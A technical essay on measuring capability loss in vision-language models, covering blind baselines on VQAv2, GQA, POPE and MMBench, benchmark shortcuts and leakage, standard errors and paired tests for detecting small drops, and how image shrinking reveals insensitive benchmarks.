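Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) show in *Cambrian-1* how large this effect can be. They trained many LLaVA-style models on the same data with different image encoders. Most of the encoders were more or less suitable, but the one from SAM, a network for outlining objects, worked very badly with the language model. The table compares the SAM encoder with the usual CLIP encoder, in models trained without a separate first stage for the connector.

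| Test | CLIP encoder | SAM encoder | SAM score as a share of CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 61.5 | 20.3 | 33% |
| GQA | 62.3 | 39.9 | 64% |
| ScienceQA | 69.9 | 65.5 | 94% |

The SAM model's MMBench score is almost the same as LLaVA-1.5's blind score, and its GQA score is close to those of blind models. It seems to have learned almost nothing from the images. Yet on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, it scores nearly as well as the CLIP model.

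This experiment gives a useful lower reference point for compression or fine-tuning, but only by analogy, because it did not damage a working model. A model that retains 64 percent of its GQA score can have lost almost all of its useful vision.

### Blind baselines on the five tests

Published blind results for recent models cover only some of the five tests, and they don't all measure the same thing.

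| Test | Blind result | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Over 70% | Items that at least one of 27 models answered correctly |
| GQA | About 40% | Average accuracy of LLaVA-style models |
| POPE | 50% | Accuracy of a constant answer, not a measured blind score |
| MMBench | 15.5 to 26.2% | Accuracy of ten models under CircularEval |
| LLaVA-Bench | None found | |

The VQAv2 figure is easy to misread. Joshi and colleagues, who work for the data-curation company DatologyAI, gave 27 models with up to 10 billion parameters the questions without the images. They counted an item as solvable if even one model got it right. If all 27 models answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, the probability that at least one would be right is

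$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{27} \approx 0.99999999$$

So the count includes nearly every yes-or-no question, however much the answer depends on the image. Each model's accuracy without the image could be well below 70 percent. The language-only model of 2016 scored 43 percent, and there seems to be no comparable figure for a current model.

Tong and colleagues found that blind models scored nearly 40 points above random guessing on GQA. Guessing from a list of almost 1,900 answers scores close to zero, so the blind models scored about 40 percent, close to the 41 percent scored by the 2019 blind model. Much better language models have hardly raised the blind score, perhaps because GQA excludes questions that require outside knowledge.

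The ten models tested on MMBench scored between 63.4 and 82.4 percent with the images, so the images account for most of their scores. The results date from March 2024, before MMBench version 1.1, and scores without the images may be lower on the current questions.

On POPE, a model that can't see the image could do better than one that always gives the same answer if it knew which objects are common in photographs. For LLaVA-Bench, the closest evidence of scoring without looking is the Vision-Flan experiment, in which a language model that hadn't been trained to read visual tokens still did well.

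### Higher blind scores with newer language models

Blind scores seem to have risen on benchmarks that test knowledge. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, only the text of 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks. Each model answered every item eight times. The models averaged 66.7 percent on AI2D, which covers school science diagrams, and 51.2 percent on MMMU, which has college-level questions in many subjects. In the 2024 study, the much larger GPT-4V scored 62.5 and 45.1 percent blind on the same benchmarks, though the two studies used different procedures.

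None of the five tests is among the 18, so these figures can't fill the gaps in the table above. They do show a risk in comparing two versions of a model. If the newer one has a better language model, its higher blind score can offset weaker vision and leave the total unchanged.

*HumanVQA* (2026) reports models' accuracy on 960 items with answer options. Accuracy ranged from 57 to 94 percent with the images and from 49 to 60 percent without them. The strongest models therefore gained a great deal from the images, but the weakest model with images did no better than some models without them.

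How much a test depends on the image also varies with the ability it covers. In Joshi and colleagues' study, removing the images lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on counting questions but only 13.0 points on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics may have fallen less partly because small models read mathematical diagrams badly even when they have them.

Yuan and colleagues removed items that models could answer without seeing the image, along with very easy and faulty ones, and kept 31 percent of the original pool. The ranking of 27 models barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new rankings. Items that can be answered without the image thus seem to do little harm when the goal is to rank models that differ widely in overall ability. They do more harm when the goal is to check whether a change has damaged a model, because they raise the scores before and after the change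 by about the same amount.

### Training a blind model on the test's own text

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image. It doesn't measure what a model could learn from patterns in the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to find such patterns before a benchmark is released:

1. Divide the test items at random into five equal parts.
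2. Train a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the parts, without the images.
3. Test it on the fifth part. For multiple-choice items, the score is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For numerical items, the score depends on how close its answer is.
4. Repeat this until each part has served once as the test, so that every item has a score from a model that never trained on it.
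5. Subtract the score that the same language model gets without this training.

An item with a high score in step 4 can probably be answered without the image. The result in step 5 separates two possible reasons for this, patterns in the test and knowledge the model already had.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
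| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench tests spatial understanding of indoor videos, and CV-Bench tests counting, position and depth. Both generate questions from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that include one. A model can learn these patterns from a few hundred examples.

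MMMU has few patterns of this kind, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3 percent of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, presumably from knowledge.

An ordinary blind test can miss differences between benchmarks that appear only after training. Before training, the language model scored 24.2 percent on MMStar and 25.5 percent on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to guessing. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on those VSI-Bench questions.

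The gains vary between runs and with the metric used. Repeated runs on CV-Bench gave gains of 13 to 18 points, and the result for MMMU changes from −0.7 to +5.4 when it is measured by accuracy instead of probability. A small gain proves little, because a stronger language model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

Brown and colleagues didn't test any of the five benchmarks, but POPE looks vulnerable. In its popular setting, the absent objects are always among the most common ones in COCO, while the present objects can be anything in the picture. The answer to a question about a toaster is therefore almost certainly "yes". A blind model that learned to answer "no" for very common objects and "yes" for the rest should score above 50 percent by a good margin, though nobody seems to have measured how large it is.

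### Knowledge, filtering and paired questions

One reply to these results is that using knowledge is legitimate, as Kervadec and colleagues argued about VQA-CP. Answering correctly without the image also doesn't show that a model ignored the image when it had one. It may have based its answer on the white toilet in the picture. Brown and colleagues partly accept this, since they let the benchmark's designers decide whether to rewrite a suspicious question, vary the answers or change nothing.

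This reply is a better defense of the model than of the test. If a model answers "white" both with and without the picture, it will usually still get the item right after its vision has failed. The item reveals the failure only if the damaged vision misleads the model, for example by making the toilet look blue.

The simplest remedy is to remove the items that blind models answer correctly, but this can create a new bias. Removing every toilet-color question with the answer "white" leaves only toilets of other colors, so a model could do better by avoiding the usual answer, as with VQA-CP. Strict filtering can also make a test too hard. MMStar's 1,500 questions were chosen by hand from those that at most two of eight language models could answer from the text. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters scores 30.3 percent on them, compared with 24.6 percent for random choice, so damage to the model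 can lower its score by only about 6 points before it reaches chance.

*VisualOverload* (2025), a benchmark of crowded scenes, uses a less strict filter. It identified questions that three strong models all answered correctly without the image, and removed only those whose wording gave away the answer. After this, performance without the images was close to chance on most tasks.

*NaturalBench* (2024) makes blind guessing useless without removing the common answers. Each test sample has two images and two questions, and every question has a different answer for each image. For two photographs of a dog and a ball, the correct answers could look like this:

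| Question | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog lying down? | Yes | No |
| Is the ball in the dog's mouth? | No | Yes |

As with VQAv2's pairs, a blind model can't answer the same question correctly for both photographs. If a model gets credit only when all four answers are right, a blind model scores zero, and so does a model that always says "yes". Random guessing succeeds one time in 16 on average. For a before-and-after comparison, researchers could also score VQAv2's pairs jointly, as Goyal and colleagues did.

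### Training on the same dataset

Many later models are trained on LLaVA-1.5's data, which includes examples from the training splits of VQAv2 and GQA. For example, Tong and colleagues trained their comparison models on LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples plus about 43,500 from AI2D and two document and chart datasets. POPE, MMBench and LLaVA-Bench have no training splits, though LLaVA's training examples closely resemble the COCO half of LLaVA-Bench.

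Training on a benchmark's training split is legitimate, but it changes what the score means. LLaVA-1.5 was trained on GQA's training split, so its GQA score measures how well it answers new questions that share templates, vocabulary and common answers with its training data. A model without that training may interpret images just as well and still score lower.

Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench to show how much of the benefit of such practice can come from text. They trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated from the benchmark's templates, using different indoor scenes.

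| LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
| After the extra training | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |

Training raised the ordinary score by 20.4 points and the blind score by 18.8, so the gap between them, which reflects the model's dependence on the video, grew by only 1.6 points. Removing 54 percent of the questions, chosen for their predictable answers, left a gap of 16.7 points after training, compared with 12.4 when the same share was removed at random. The predictable questions had therefore hidden some of the model's visual improvement.

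The same thing could happen when developers repair a compressed model by retraining it on LLaVA-1.5's data. Its VQAv2 and GQA scores might recover because it has relearned the usual answers, even though its vision is still worse than before compression. Blind scores for both versions of the model would help reveal this, as would results on MMBench, which has no training split.

### Leaked test items

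Leakage means that the training data included the test item and its answer. A model can then answer correctly from memory, which is not evidence that it can handle new images or questions.

Finding the same image in a model's training data and in a test isn't enough to establish leakage. Tong and colleagues compared compact fingerprints of the images in LLaVA-1.5's training data with fingerprints of the images in several tests. They found 533 matches among 4,377 MMBench images, or 12.2 percent, and none among GQA's 398. The MMBench total probably includes each rotation of the answer options as a separate item, as in Saxena and colleagues' study.

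They argue that an item consists of an image and a question, so a model that has seen the image with a different question has not trained on the test. This definition is right, but having seen the image may still help the model. If the image's training caption mentions a red kettle, the model could remember that when a test question asks for the kettle's color. They leave measuring this effect to future research.

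*20/20 Vision Language Models* (DatologyAI, 2026) describes a method that flags a training example only if both its image and its text match a test example. Matching images alone would discard useful training examples that ask something else about the same picture, and matching text alone would flag standard questions such as "What is the title of this chart?", which occur with thousands of different charts.

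The method first uses an image network, DINOv2, to turn every picture into a vector, and keeps training examples whose similarity to a test image is at least 0.95. It then joins each test question to its answer and splits the result into overlapping sequences of four words, or three if the text has fewer than ten words. The text score is the share of these sequences that also occur in the training example:

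$$C = \frac{|N(x_{\text{test}}) \cap N(x_{\text{train}})|}{|N(x_{\text{test}})|}$$

Here $N(x)$ is the set of word sequences in $x$. By default, the method removes a training example if $C$ is at least 0.8. The denominator counts only the test item's sequences, so $C$ doesn't fall when a training example includes a long explanation along with the test question.

The test item "What color is the dog?" with the answer "brown" has four three-word sequences, and only the last contains the answer. A training example with the same photograph, question and answer shares all four, so $C$ is 1 and the method removes it. If the training answer is "black" instead, only three match, so $C$ is 0.75 and the example stays.

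The rule also misses some examples that reveal test answers. An example with the same photograph, the question "Is the dog brown?" and the answer "yes" reveals the test answer but shares at most two of the four sequences. DatologyAI adjusts the text threshold for some benchmarks, and checks only for near-identical images in benchmarks with no useful text.

In a training corpus of about 10 million examples, the method flagged 0.19 percent as overlapping with at least one of 62 evaluations. VQAv2 had the largest share, 0.071 percent, or roughly 7,000 examples. This is a small number next to the 214,000 items in VQAv2's validation split, though one training example can contain several questions about an image. Training on similar questions could therefore explain much more of a VQAv2 score in this corpus than copied items, which could explain only a small part.

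The method can't detect what the language model memorized before it was connected to an image encoder. It also requires access to the training data, so outsiders can't apply it to a model whose data is secret.

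## How small a drop each test can register

A model's score depends partly on which questions the test contains. Li and colleagues wrote 3,000 questions for each setting of POPE. On another 3,000 of the same type about other photographs, the same model would get a slightly different score. Statisticians call this difference sampling error. If a change lowers a model's score by less than the usual sampling error, the drop is weak evidence that the model would also do worse on new questions.

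### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model would answer 87 percent of all such questions correctly. On 3,000 of them picked at random, it should get about 2,610 right, but it might get 2,590 or 2,630, depending on the selection. The standard error is the typical size of this deviation. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent questions, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error in this example is 0.61 percentage points, or about 18 questions. Roughly 95 percent of random selections of questions give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, which here is 1.2 points. Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

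Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score. The formula for the standard error treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The developers of these tests didn't draw their questions that way, so the standard error only approximates how much a score would vary if they wrote new questions by the same method.

| Test and split | Questions | Assumed accuracy | Standard error, in points |
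|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, test-dev | 107,394 | 80% | 0.12 |
| GQA, test-dev | 12,578 | 62% | 0.43 |
| POPE, one setting | 3,000 | 87% | 0.61 |
| MMBench, test | about 1,930 | 63% | 1.10 |
| MMBench, development | 1,292 | 63% | 1.34 |

The size of VQAv2's test-dev split comes from a dataset card on Hugging Face. The accuracies for GQA, POPE and MMBench are close to those of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. VQAv2 gives partial credit, so its scores vary less than they would under all-or-nothing marking, and its true standard error is slightly below 0.12.

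Scores for single MMBench abilities are much less precise. With 50 development questions and an accuracy of 60 percent, an ability score has a standard error of about 7 points.

The formula also doesn't apply to POPE's main score, F1, because F1 isn't an average over questions. Researchers can use bootstrapping instead. They draw thousands of random samples from the test's questions, with some questions repeated and others left out, and recalculate F1 for each sample. The spread of these F1 scores estimates the standard error.

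### Comparing two versions item by item

Two versions of a model answer the same test questions, so a selection that happens to be hard lowers both scores, and much of the sampling error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A researcher who knows only the total scores can calculate the standard error of the difference as $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$, which is 0.88 points for POPE accuracies of 87 and 86 percent. This formula doesn't account for the cancellation because it treats the versions as if they had answered different questions.

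A paired comparison takes advantage of this. Each item gets a difference of 1 if the change turned a right answer wrong, −1 if it turned a wrong answer right, and 0 if the outcome stayed the same. Let $d$ be the share of items that flipped in either direction and $\delta$ the average difference, which is the net drop. The squared difference is 1 for every flip and 0 for every other item, so its average is $d$. The variance is this average minus the square of the mean, and the standard error is

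$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that, of 3,000 questions, 5 percent turn wrong and 4 percent turn right. Then $d$ is 0.09, $\delta$ is 0.01, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 - 0.0001}{3000}} \approx 0.0055$$

The drop is 1 point with a standard error of 0.55. The 95 percent interval runs from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.1, so the result is compatible with either no drop or a drop of 2 points. Without pairing, the same precision would require about 2.6 times as many questions.

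The number of flips matters as much as the drop. If only 1.5 percent of the answers had turned wrong and 0.5 percent right, the drop would still be 1 point, but the standard error would be 0.26 points. Chance alone would then be very unlikely to explain the drop.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the flips. If a change makes a model neither better nor worse overall, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In the example above, 150 of 270 flips were for the worse. The probability of at least 150 heads in 270 tosses is about 4 percent, just under the usual 5 percent limit.

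This one-sided test detects a drop that the interval did not, because it checks only for losses. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researcher chose it before seeing the results. Either way, the evidence for a drop is modest.

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on language models without image input. They stored some of Llama-3.1 8B's intermediate results in a less precise 8-bit format, which lowered its accuracy on 25,282 questions by 0.79 points. The paired standard error was 0.19, so the drop was clearly more than chance. Calculating the standard error from only the two overall accuracies would have given about 0.44, and the drop would have fallen just short of the 1.96 standard errors usually required.

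Outsiders can't count flips where the reference answers are secret, as on VQAv2's test-dev split and MMBench's test split, but they can count the items on which the model's answer changed. An item can flip only if the model's answer to it changes, or, under CircularEval, if its answer changes in at least one rotation. The share of items with changed answers is therefore an upper limit for $d$, which gives an upper limit for the standard error.

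### How many answers flip

Some answers change even when the model stays the same. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B twice with identical settings, 1.3 percent of the outcomes differed, even under greedy decoding. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding depends on details such as which requests they process together. Using different hardware or software raised the share to 2.4–2.8 percent, and compressing the model's weights raised it to 4.5–12.6 percent.

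*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between pairs of language models on particular tasks. The median share of flips was about five times the median net change in accuracy.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence for vision-language models in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*. They connected LLaVA-1.5 to a different image encoder and added a module meant to repair the encoder's output for blurred, noisy or badly exposed images. The module lowered POPE accuracy by 1.51 points (95 percent interval, 1.23 to 1.77). GQA accuracy fell by 0.17 points, but the interval ran from a gain of 0.11 to a loss of 0.44, so that result alone doesn't show any harm.

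They don't report how many answers flipped, but the widths of their intervals imply that between about 2 and 7 percent did across their comparisons on VQAv2, GQA and POPE. For planning a test of a modest change, 5 percent therefore seems a reasonable guess and 10 percent a cautious one.

### From a standard error to a detectable drop

A true drop of exactly 1.96 standard errors is not reliably detectable, because sampling error will make the observed drop smaller than that about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop, it must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, for a total of 2.8. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, combine this with the paired standard error:

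$$\delta^* \approx 2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The estimate omits the small term $\delta^2$, so it is slightly conservative. For one POPE setting, if 5 percent of answers flip, the smallest detectable drop $\delta^*$ is 1.1 points.

Their own experiment was too small to show that compression was harmless. They compared four language models with their 4-bit versions on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. If 10 percent of the answers flip, a comparison of that size can reliably detect only drops of about 4 points or more, and the largest change they observed was 3.2 points. They couldn't check how many answers had flipped because they hadn't saved the results for individual questions.

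### Questions about the same image

All these formulas assume independent questions, but POPE has six questions about each of its 500 images. If a photograph is dark or cluttered, a damaged model may get several wrong together, so six questions about one image provide less information than one question about each of six images.

Clustered standard errors correct for this by treating each image as a group. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula can be written as

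$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(D_i - \delta)\Big)^2}$$

Here $D_i$ is the difference for item $i$ and $c$ is an image. The formula sums the differences within each image, then squares each sum. If all six answers about one photograph become wrong, they add about 6² = 36 to the total, compared with about 6 for six errors on separate images.

When Miller applied the correction to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10 percent.

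If every image has $m$ questions and the differences within an image have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. With a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.2 for POPE and 1.1 for VQAv2, which has about three questions per image in test-dev. The factor for GQA is 2.0, because its 12,578 test-dev questions cover only 398 images, or about 32 questions per image. GQA may therefore be considerably less precise than its number of questions suggests.

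The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, since there seem to be no published measurements for these tests. The correlation could even be negative. If a change makes a model more inclined to answer "yes" about a particular photograph, it may lose points on questions about absent objects and gain points on questions about present ones. These gains and losses partly cancel out within the image, which can make the clustered standard error smaller than the ordinary one.

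POPE's three settings combined have 9,000 questions, but the same 1,500 questions about present objects appear in each setting. If flips are equally common in all groups of questions and otherwise independent, the combined accuracy is only as precise as accuracy measured on 4,500 separate questions.

Zhu and colleagues resampled individual answers rather than whole images, and they warn that their intervals may not fully account for the dependence between answers about the same image. The drop they measured on POPE would still be more than five standard errors if the standard error doubled.

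### Variation between runs

A model's answers to the same questions can also vary between runs, especially if it picks words at random or reasons at length before answering. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) ran vision-language models three times, with new reasoning each time. The standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points and were larger on the benchmarks with fewer samples.

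The variation is usually smaller with greedy decoding. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points on five tasks across three runs of Qwen3-VL-8B. It also cautions against using such figures to judge whether two models differ, because every run uses the same questions and the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty.

The much larger figures in *VMMU* are harder to interpret. Over five runs with 210 questions, the standard deviations of five proprietary models' scores ranged from 1.7 to 4.2 points. Drawing 210 new questions for each run would produce standard deviations of about 2 to 3.5 points, and repeating the same questions should produce smaller ones. The runs may have used different questions, or the estimates may be high by chance.

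Miller suggests answering each question several times and averaging the results. In an example where the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. For a yes-or-no test like POPE, evaluators can instead score the probability the model assigns to the correct word, which removes the randomness of sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since that changes the behavior under study.

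Training adds another source of variation. To support a claim about a method, such as a way of fine-tuning, rather than one finished model, researchers need to repeat the training. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models three times each and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points. All three runs used the training examples in the same order, so runs that also changed the order might vary more.

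Zhu and colleagues repeated their GQA comparison with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. The repair module lowered the score each time, by 0.36, 0.17 and 0.25 points. These results make a small loss more plausible than the single interval did, though all three comparisons used the same test questions.

### LLaVA-Bench

LLaVA-Bench needs a separate calculation because GPT-4 marks its answers on a scale. On the 60 In-the-Wild questions, Liu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.0 points in LLaVA's overall score between runs. If two versions of a model both vary this much and each runs once, the standard error of the difference is

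$$\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 2.8$$

A difference must exceed 1.96 times this, or about 5.5 points, to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation. The rise from 62.8 for LLaVA to 65.4 for LLaVA-1.5 is less than half that, so one run of each model wouldn't be enough to show that the newer one was better on this test. For detailed descriptions alone, where the standard deviation was 6.3, the threshold is about 17 points.

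With one run of each version, a true difference in the overall score must be about 7.9 points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Running each version five times and comparing the averages lowers this to 3.5 points. These thresholds are rough because they depend on a standard deviation of 2.0 points estimated from only three runs, which has a 95 percent interval of about 1 to 13 points. They also apply only to these 60 questions. For a claim about new questions, the smallest detectable difference would be larger because of sampling error.

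### The smallest detectable drops

A researcher who checks many scores is likely to find an apparent drop by chance. If 20 independent ability scores are each tested at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Kübler and colleagues propose several ways to combine the results. Pooling all flips works best when the damage is spread across many benchmarks, while a test based on the clearest single drop works better when the damage is limited to one. Pooling VQAv2, GQA, one POPE setting and MMBench would mostly test VQAv2, which would contribute 86 percent of the questions.

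The table gives the smallest true drop, in percentage points, that a single planned comparison would detect 80 percent of the time at a two-sided 5 percent significance level. It uses the accuracies listed earlier, and POPE's figures are for accuracy rather than F1. The first three results columns assume independent questions. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.1 between differences on questions about the same image, and one question per image for MMBench. LLaVA-Bench's figure covers only variation between two single runs.

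| Test and split | Totals only | Paired, 5% flips | Paired, 10% flips | Paired, 5% flips, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, test-dev | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| GQA, test-dev | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| POPE, one setting | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| MMBench, test | 4.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| MMBench, development | 5.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 7.9 | – | – | – |

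## Does an unchanged score show that nothing was lost?

Suppose that a developer compresses a vision-language model and finds that its benchmark scores have hardly moved. The developer concludes that the model has lost no capability. That conclusion follows only if four premises are true:

1. The test items call on the ability that the change put at risk.
2. A model that loses the ability also loses points on those items.
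3. Gains on other items don't offset the losses.
4. The score reflects what the model can do, not how it phrases its answers.

There are reasonable arguments for all four. Compression affects the whole model, so a broad test such as VQAv2 or MMBench should include some items on which the model does worse. Severe damage does lower the scores. A random disturbance seems far more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. A developer who uses the same prompt before and after compression can expect answers in the same form.

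### Damage of a known kind

To test the first two premises, researchers need a loss they can be sure of. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, produced one while comparing methods of visual token compression, which discard or merge visual tokens to save computation. They used Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images of many sizes and turns smaller images into fewer tokens. They tried four compression methods and, as a baseline, simply shrank each image before the model received it. To remove a share $C$ of the tokens, they divided the image's width and height by $D$:

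$$\frac{1}{D^2} = 1 - C$$

Halving the width and height removes 75 percent of the tokens, and dividing them by five removes 96 percent.

Shrinking the images is a useful check on the benchmarks because it removes fine detail while leaving large objects recognizable. Letters on a chart that are 10 pixels tall become 5 pixels tall when the image's height and width are halved, and 2 pixels tall, too small to read, when they are divided by five. A dog that fills half the picture is still easy to recognize. If a model's score on a benchmark hardly falls after shrinking, the benchmark can't depend much on fine detail.

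| Test | All tokens | 75% removed | 96% removed | 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.3 | 59.2 | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| MMBench | 78.9 | 75.0 | 62.0 | 51.6 |
| POPE | 88.4 | 86.2 | 78.8 | 72.8 |
| OCRBench | 80.7 | 64.9 | 32.3 | 13.2 |
| ChartQA | 81.6 | 65.0 | 11.7 | 12.1 |

OCRBench tests reading text in images, and ChartQA tests answering questions about charts. Halving the images lowered both scores by about 16 points, while GQA, MMBench and POPE fell by 2 to 4. A paired comparison can detect these smaller drops, so the three scores did reveal some damage, but they gave little indication of how serious it was for reading.

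Choosing a compression method by its POPE and GQA scores can mean choosing the one that most harms reading. With 75 percent of the tokens removed, PruMerge+ had the highest POPE score (87.2) and the highest GQA score (59.4) of the four methods, but also the lowest OCRBench score, which fell from 80.7 to 33.9.

Shrinking the image often did better than the specialized methods. With 93.75 percent of the tokens removed, shrinking scored 66.4 percent on MMBench, while the best of the four specialized methods scored 57.1. Liao and colleagues conclude that many items in general benchmarks need only a rough view of the image. That undermines the first premise for any change that mainly affects fine detail. The result doesn't apply directly to every kind of damage, because shrinking blurs the whole image evenly, while other changes may affect particular regions or the language model.

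### Retention with and without correction

Retention understates a loss when a model can earn points without seeing the image. Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, correct for this by counting only the part of an accuracy that a model can lose. For accuracy $a$ on questions with $k$ options, that part is

$$a_{\text{true}} = \frac{ka - 1}{k - 1}$$

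On a yes-or-no test, an accuracy of 88.4 percent becomes 76.8 percent. Dividing the corrected scores gives a corrected retention, which can also be written with the score $c$ that a model would get without vision:

$$R_c = \frac{S_{\text{after}} - c}{S_{\text{before}} - c}$$

For POPE accuracy, $c$ is 50. Random guessing scores almost nothing on GQA or ChartQA, but a model can score much higher by relying on language priors. When Palacios and colleagues tested seven models without the images, the average scores were about 37 on GQA, 23 on MMBench and 12 on ChartQA. Qwen2-VL wasn't among the seven, so the corrected figures below are estimates.

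| Test | Assumed score without vision | Retention, 75% removed | Corrected | Retention, 96% removed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 37 | 95% | 88% | 80% | 52% |
| MMBench | 23 | 95% | 93% | 79% | 70% |
| POPE, if accuracy | 50 | 98% | 94% | 89% | 75% |
| ChartQA | 12 | 80% | 76% | 14% | 0% |

With 96 percent of the tokens removed, the model did no better on ChartQA than other models do without any image. On GQA, it kept 80 percent of its score but only about half of what vision had contributed to that score.

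Liao and colleagues don't say whether their POPE score is accuracy or F1, and the correction depends on which it is. A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 66.7. If their score is F1 and that model is the baseline, the corrected retention on POPE is 90 percent with 75 percent of the tokens removed and 56 percent with 96 percent removed.

A model without vision can get very different F1 scores on POPE. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, removed the image information from LLaVA-1.5 in several ways. When they set all the visual tokens to zero, the model answered "yes" to every POPE question and got an F1 of 66.7. When they replaced each token with an average one, it answered "yes" to 0.6 percent of the questions and got an F1 of 1.4. The model had no image information in either case, and its accuracy must have been about 50 percent both times. Accuracy is therefore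 better than F1 for measuring how much a change has harmed the model.

### Simple and difficult items

Liao and colleagues then looked for the items that do depend on detail. They discarded every item that Qwen2-VL got wrong with the full-size image, and called the rest simple if the model still got them right with the shrunken image and difficult if it did not. By definition, shrinking the image scores 100 percent on the simple items and 0 on the difficult ones. The table shows how the four compression methods did on each group with 75 percent of the tokens removed.

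| Test | Simple items | Difficult items |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 87.6–91.9 | 57.7–59.3 |
| MMBench | 93.8–95.9 | 42.4–54.8 |
| POPE | 94.5–97.5 | 65.4–72.5 |
| ChartQA | 69.0–87.3 | 35.0–51.2 |

So the other methods were most likely to cause errors on the same items where shrinking had caused them. Simple items greatly outnumber difficult ones on the general tests, so a large loss on the difficult ones has little effect on the total score. For example, if difficult items made up 5 percent of a test, a method that failed 30 percent of them would lose only 1.5 points.

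The difficult items in the study often require several small details. One is to find the wettest month in Christchurch by comparing twelve values in a chart, and another is to count the types of fruit in a bowl. Liao and colleagues checked whether brightness, contrast, colorfulness or image size could identify such items on POPE and another benchmark, MMStar, but the difficult items and the others were nearly the same in all four.

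The split can't support their stronger conclusion that advanced compression methods are better than shrinking on truly hard items. The difficult items are the ones shrinking got wrong, so it scores zero on them and almost any other method would beat it. If they had selected the items that DART, one of the four methods, got wrong, shrinking would have looked better than DART.

Some items also count as difficult only by chance. If the model correctly guessed "yes" for the full-size image and guessed "no" for the small one, the item is in the difficult group even if the question doesn't depend on fine detail. All the results come from single runs, and Qwen2-VL did all the sorting. Still, the split is a practical way to build a more sensitive test, because a developer can report results separately for the items that known damage affects.

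### Other losses, missed and detected

Fine-tuning can damage an ability that a visual test never uses. Colasurdo and colleagues worked with Janus-Pro-7B, which both answers questions about images and generates images. They trained it on Welsh text, then continued training on anime-style pictures and finally on medical abstracts. They tracked its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

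After the second step, perplexity had risen from 13.7 to 229.8 on general English text and from 9.6 to 4,634 on Welsh. The model had lost the Welsh it had just learned and much of its skill with English. Its POPE accuracy was 87.3 percent, compared with 87.5 percent before any training.

This was possible partly because Colasurdo and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers, so it never had to write anything. The model kept its POPE score as long as "yes" stayed more likely than "no" for the objects in the picture.

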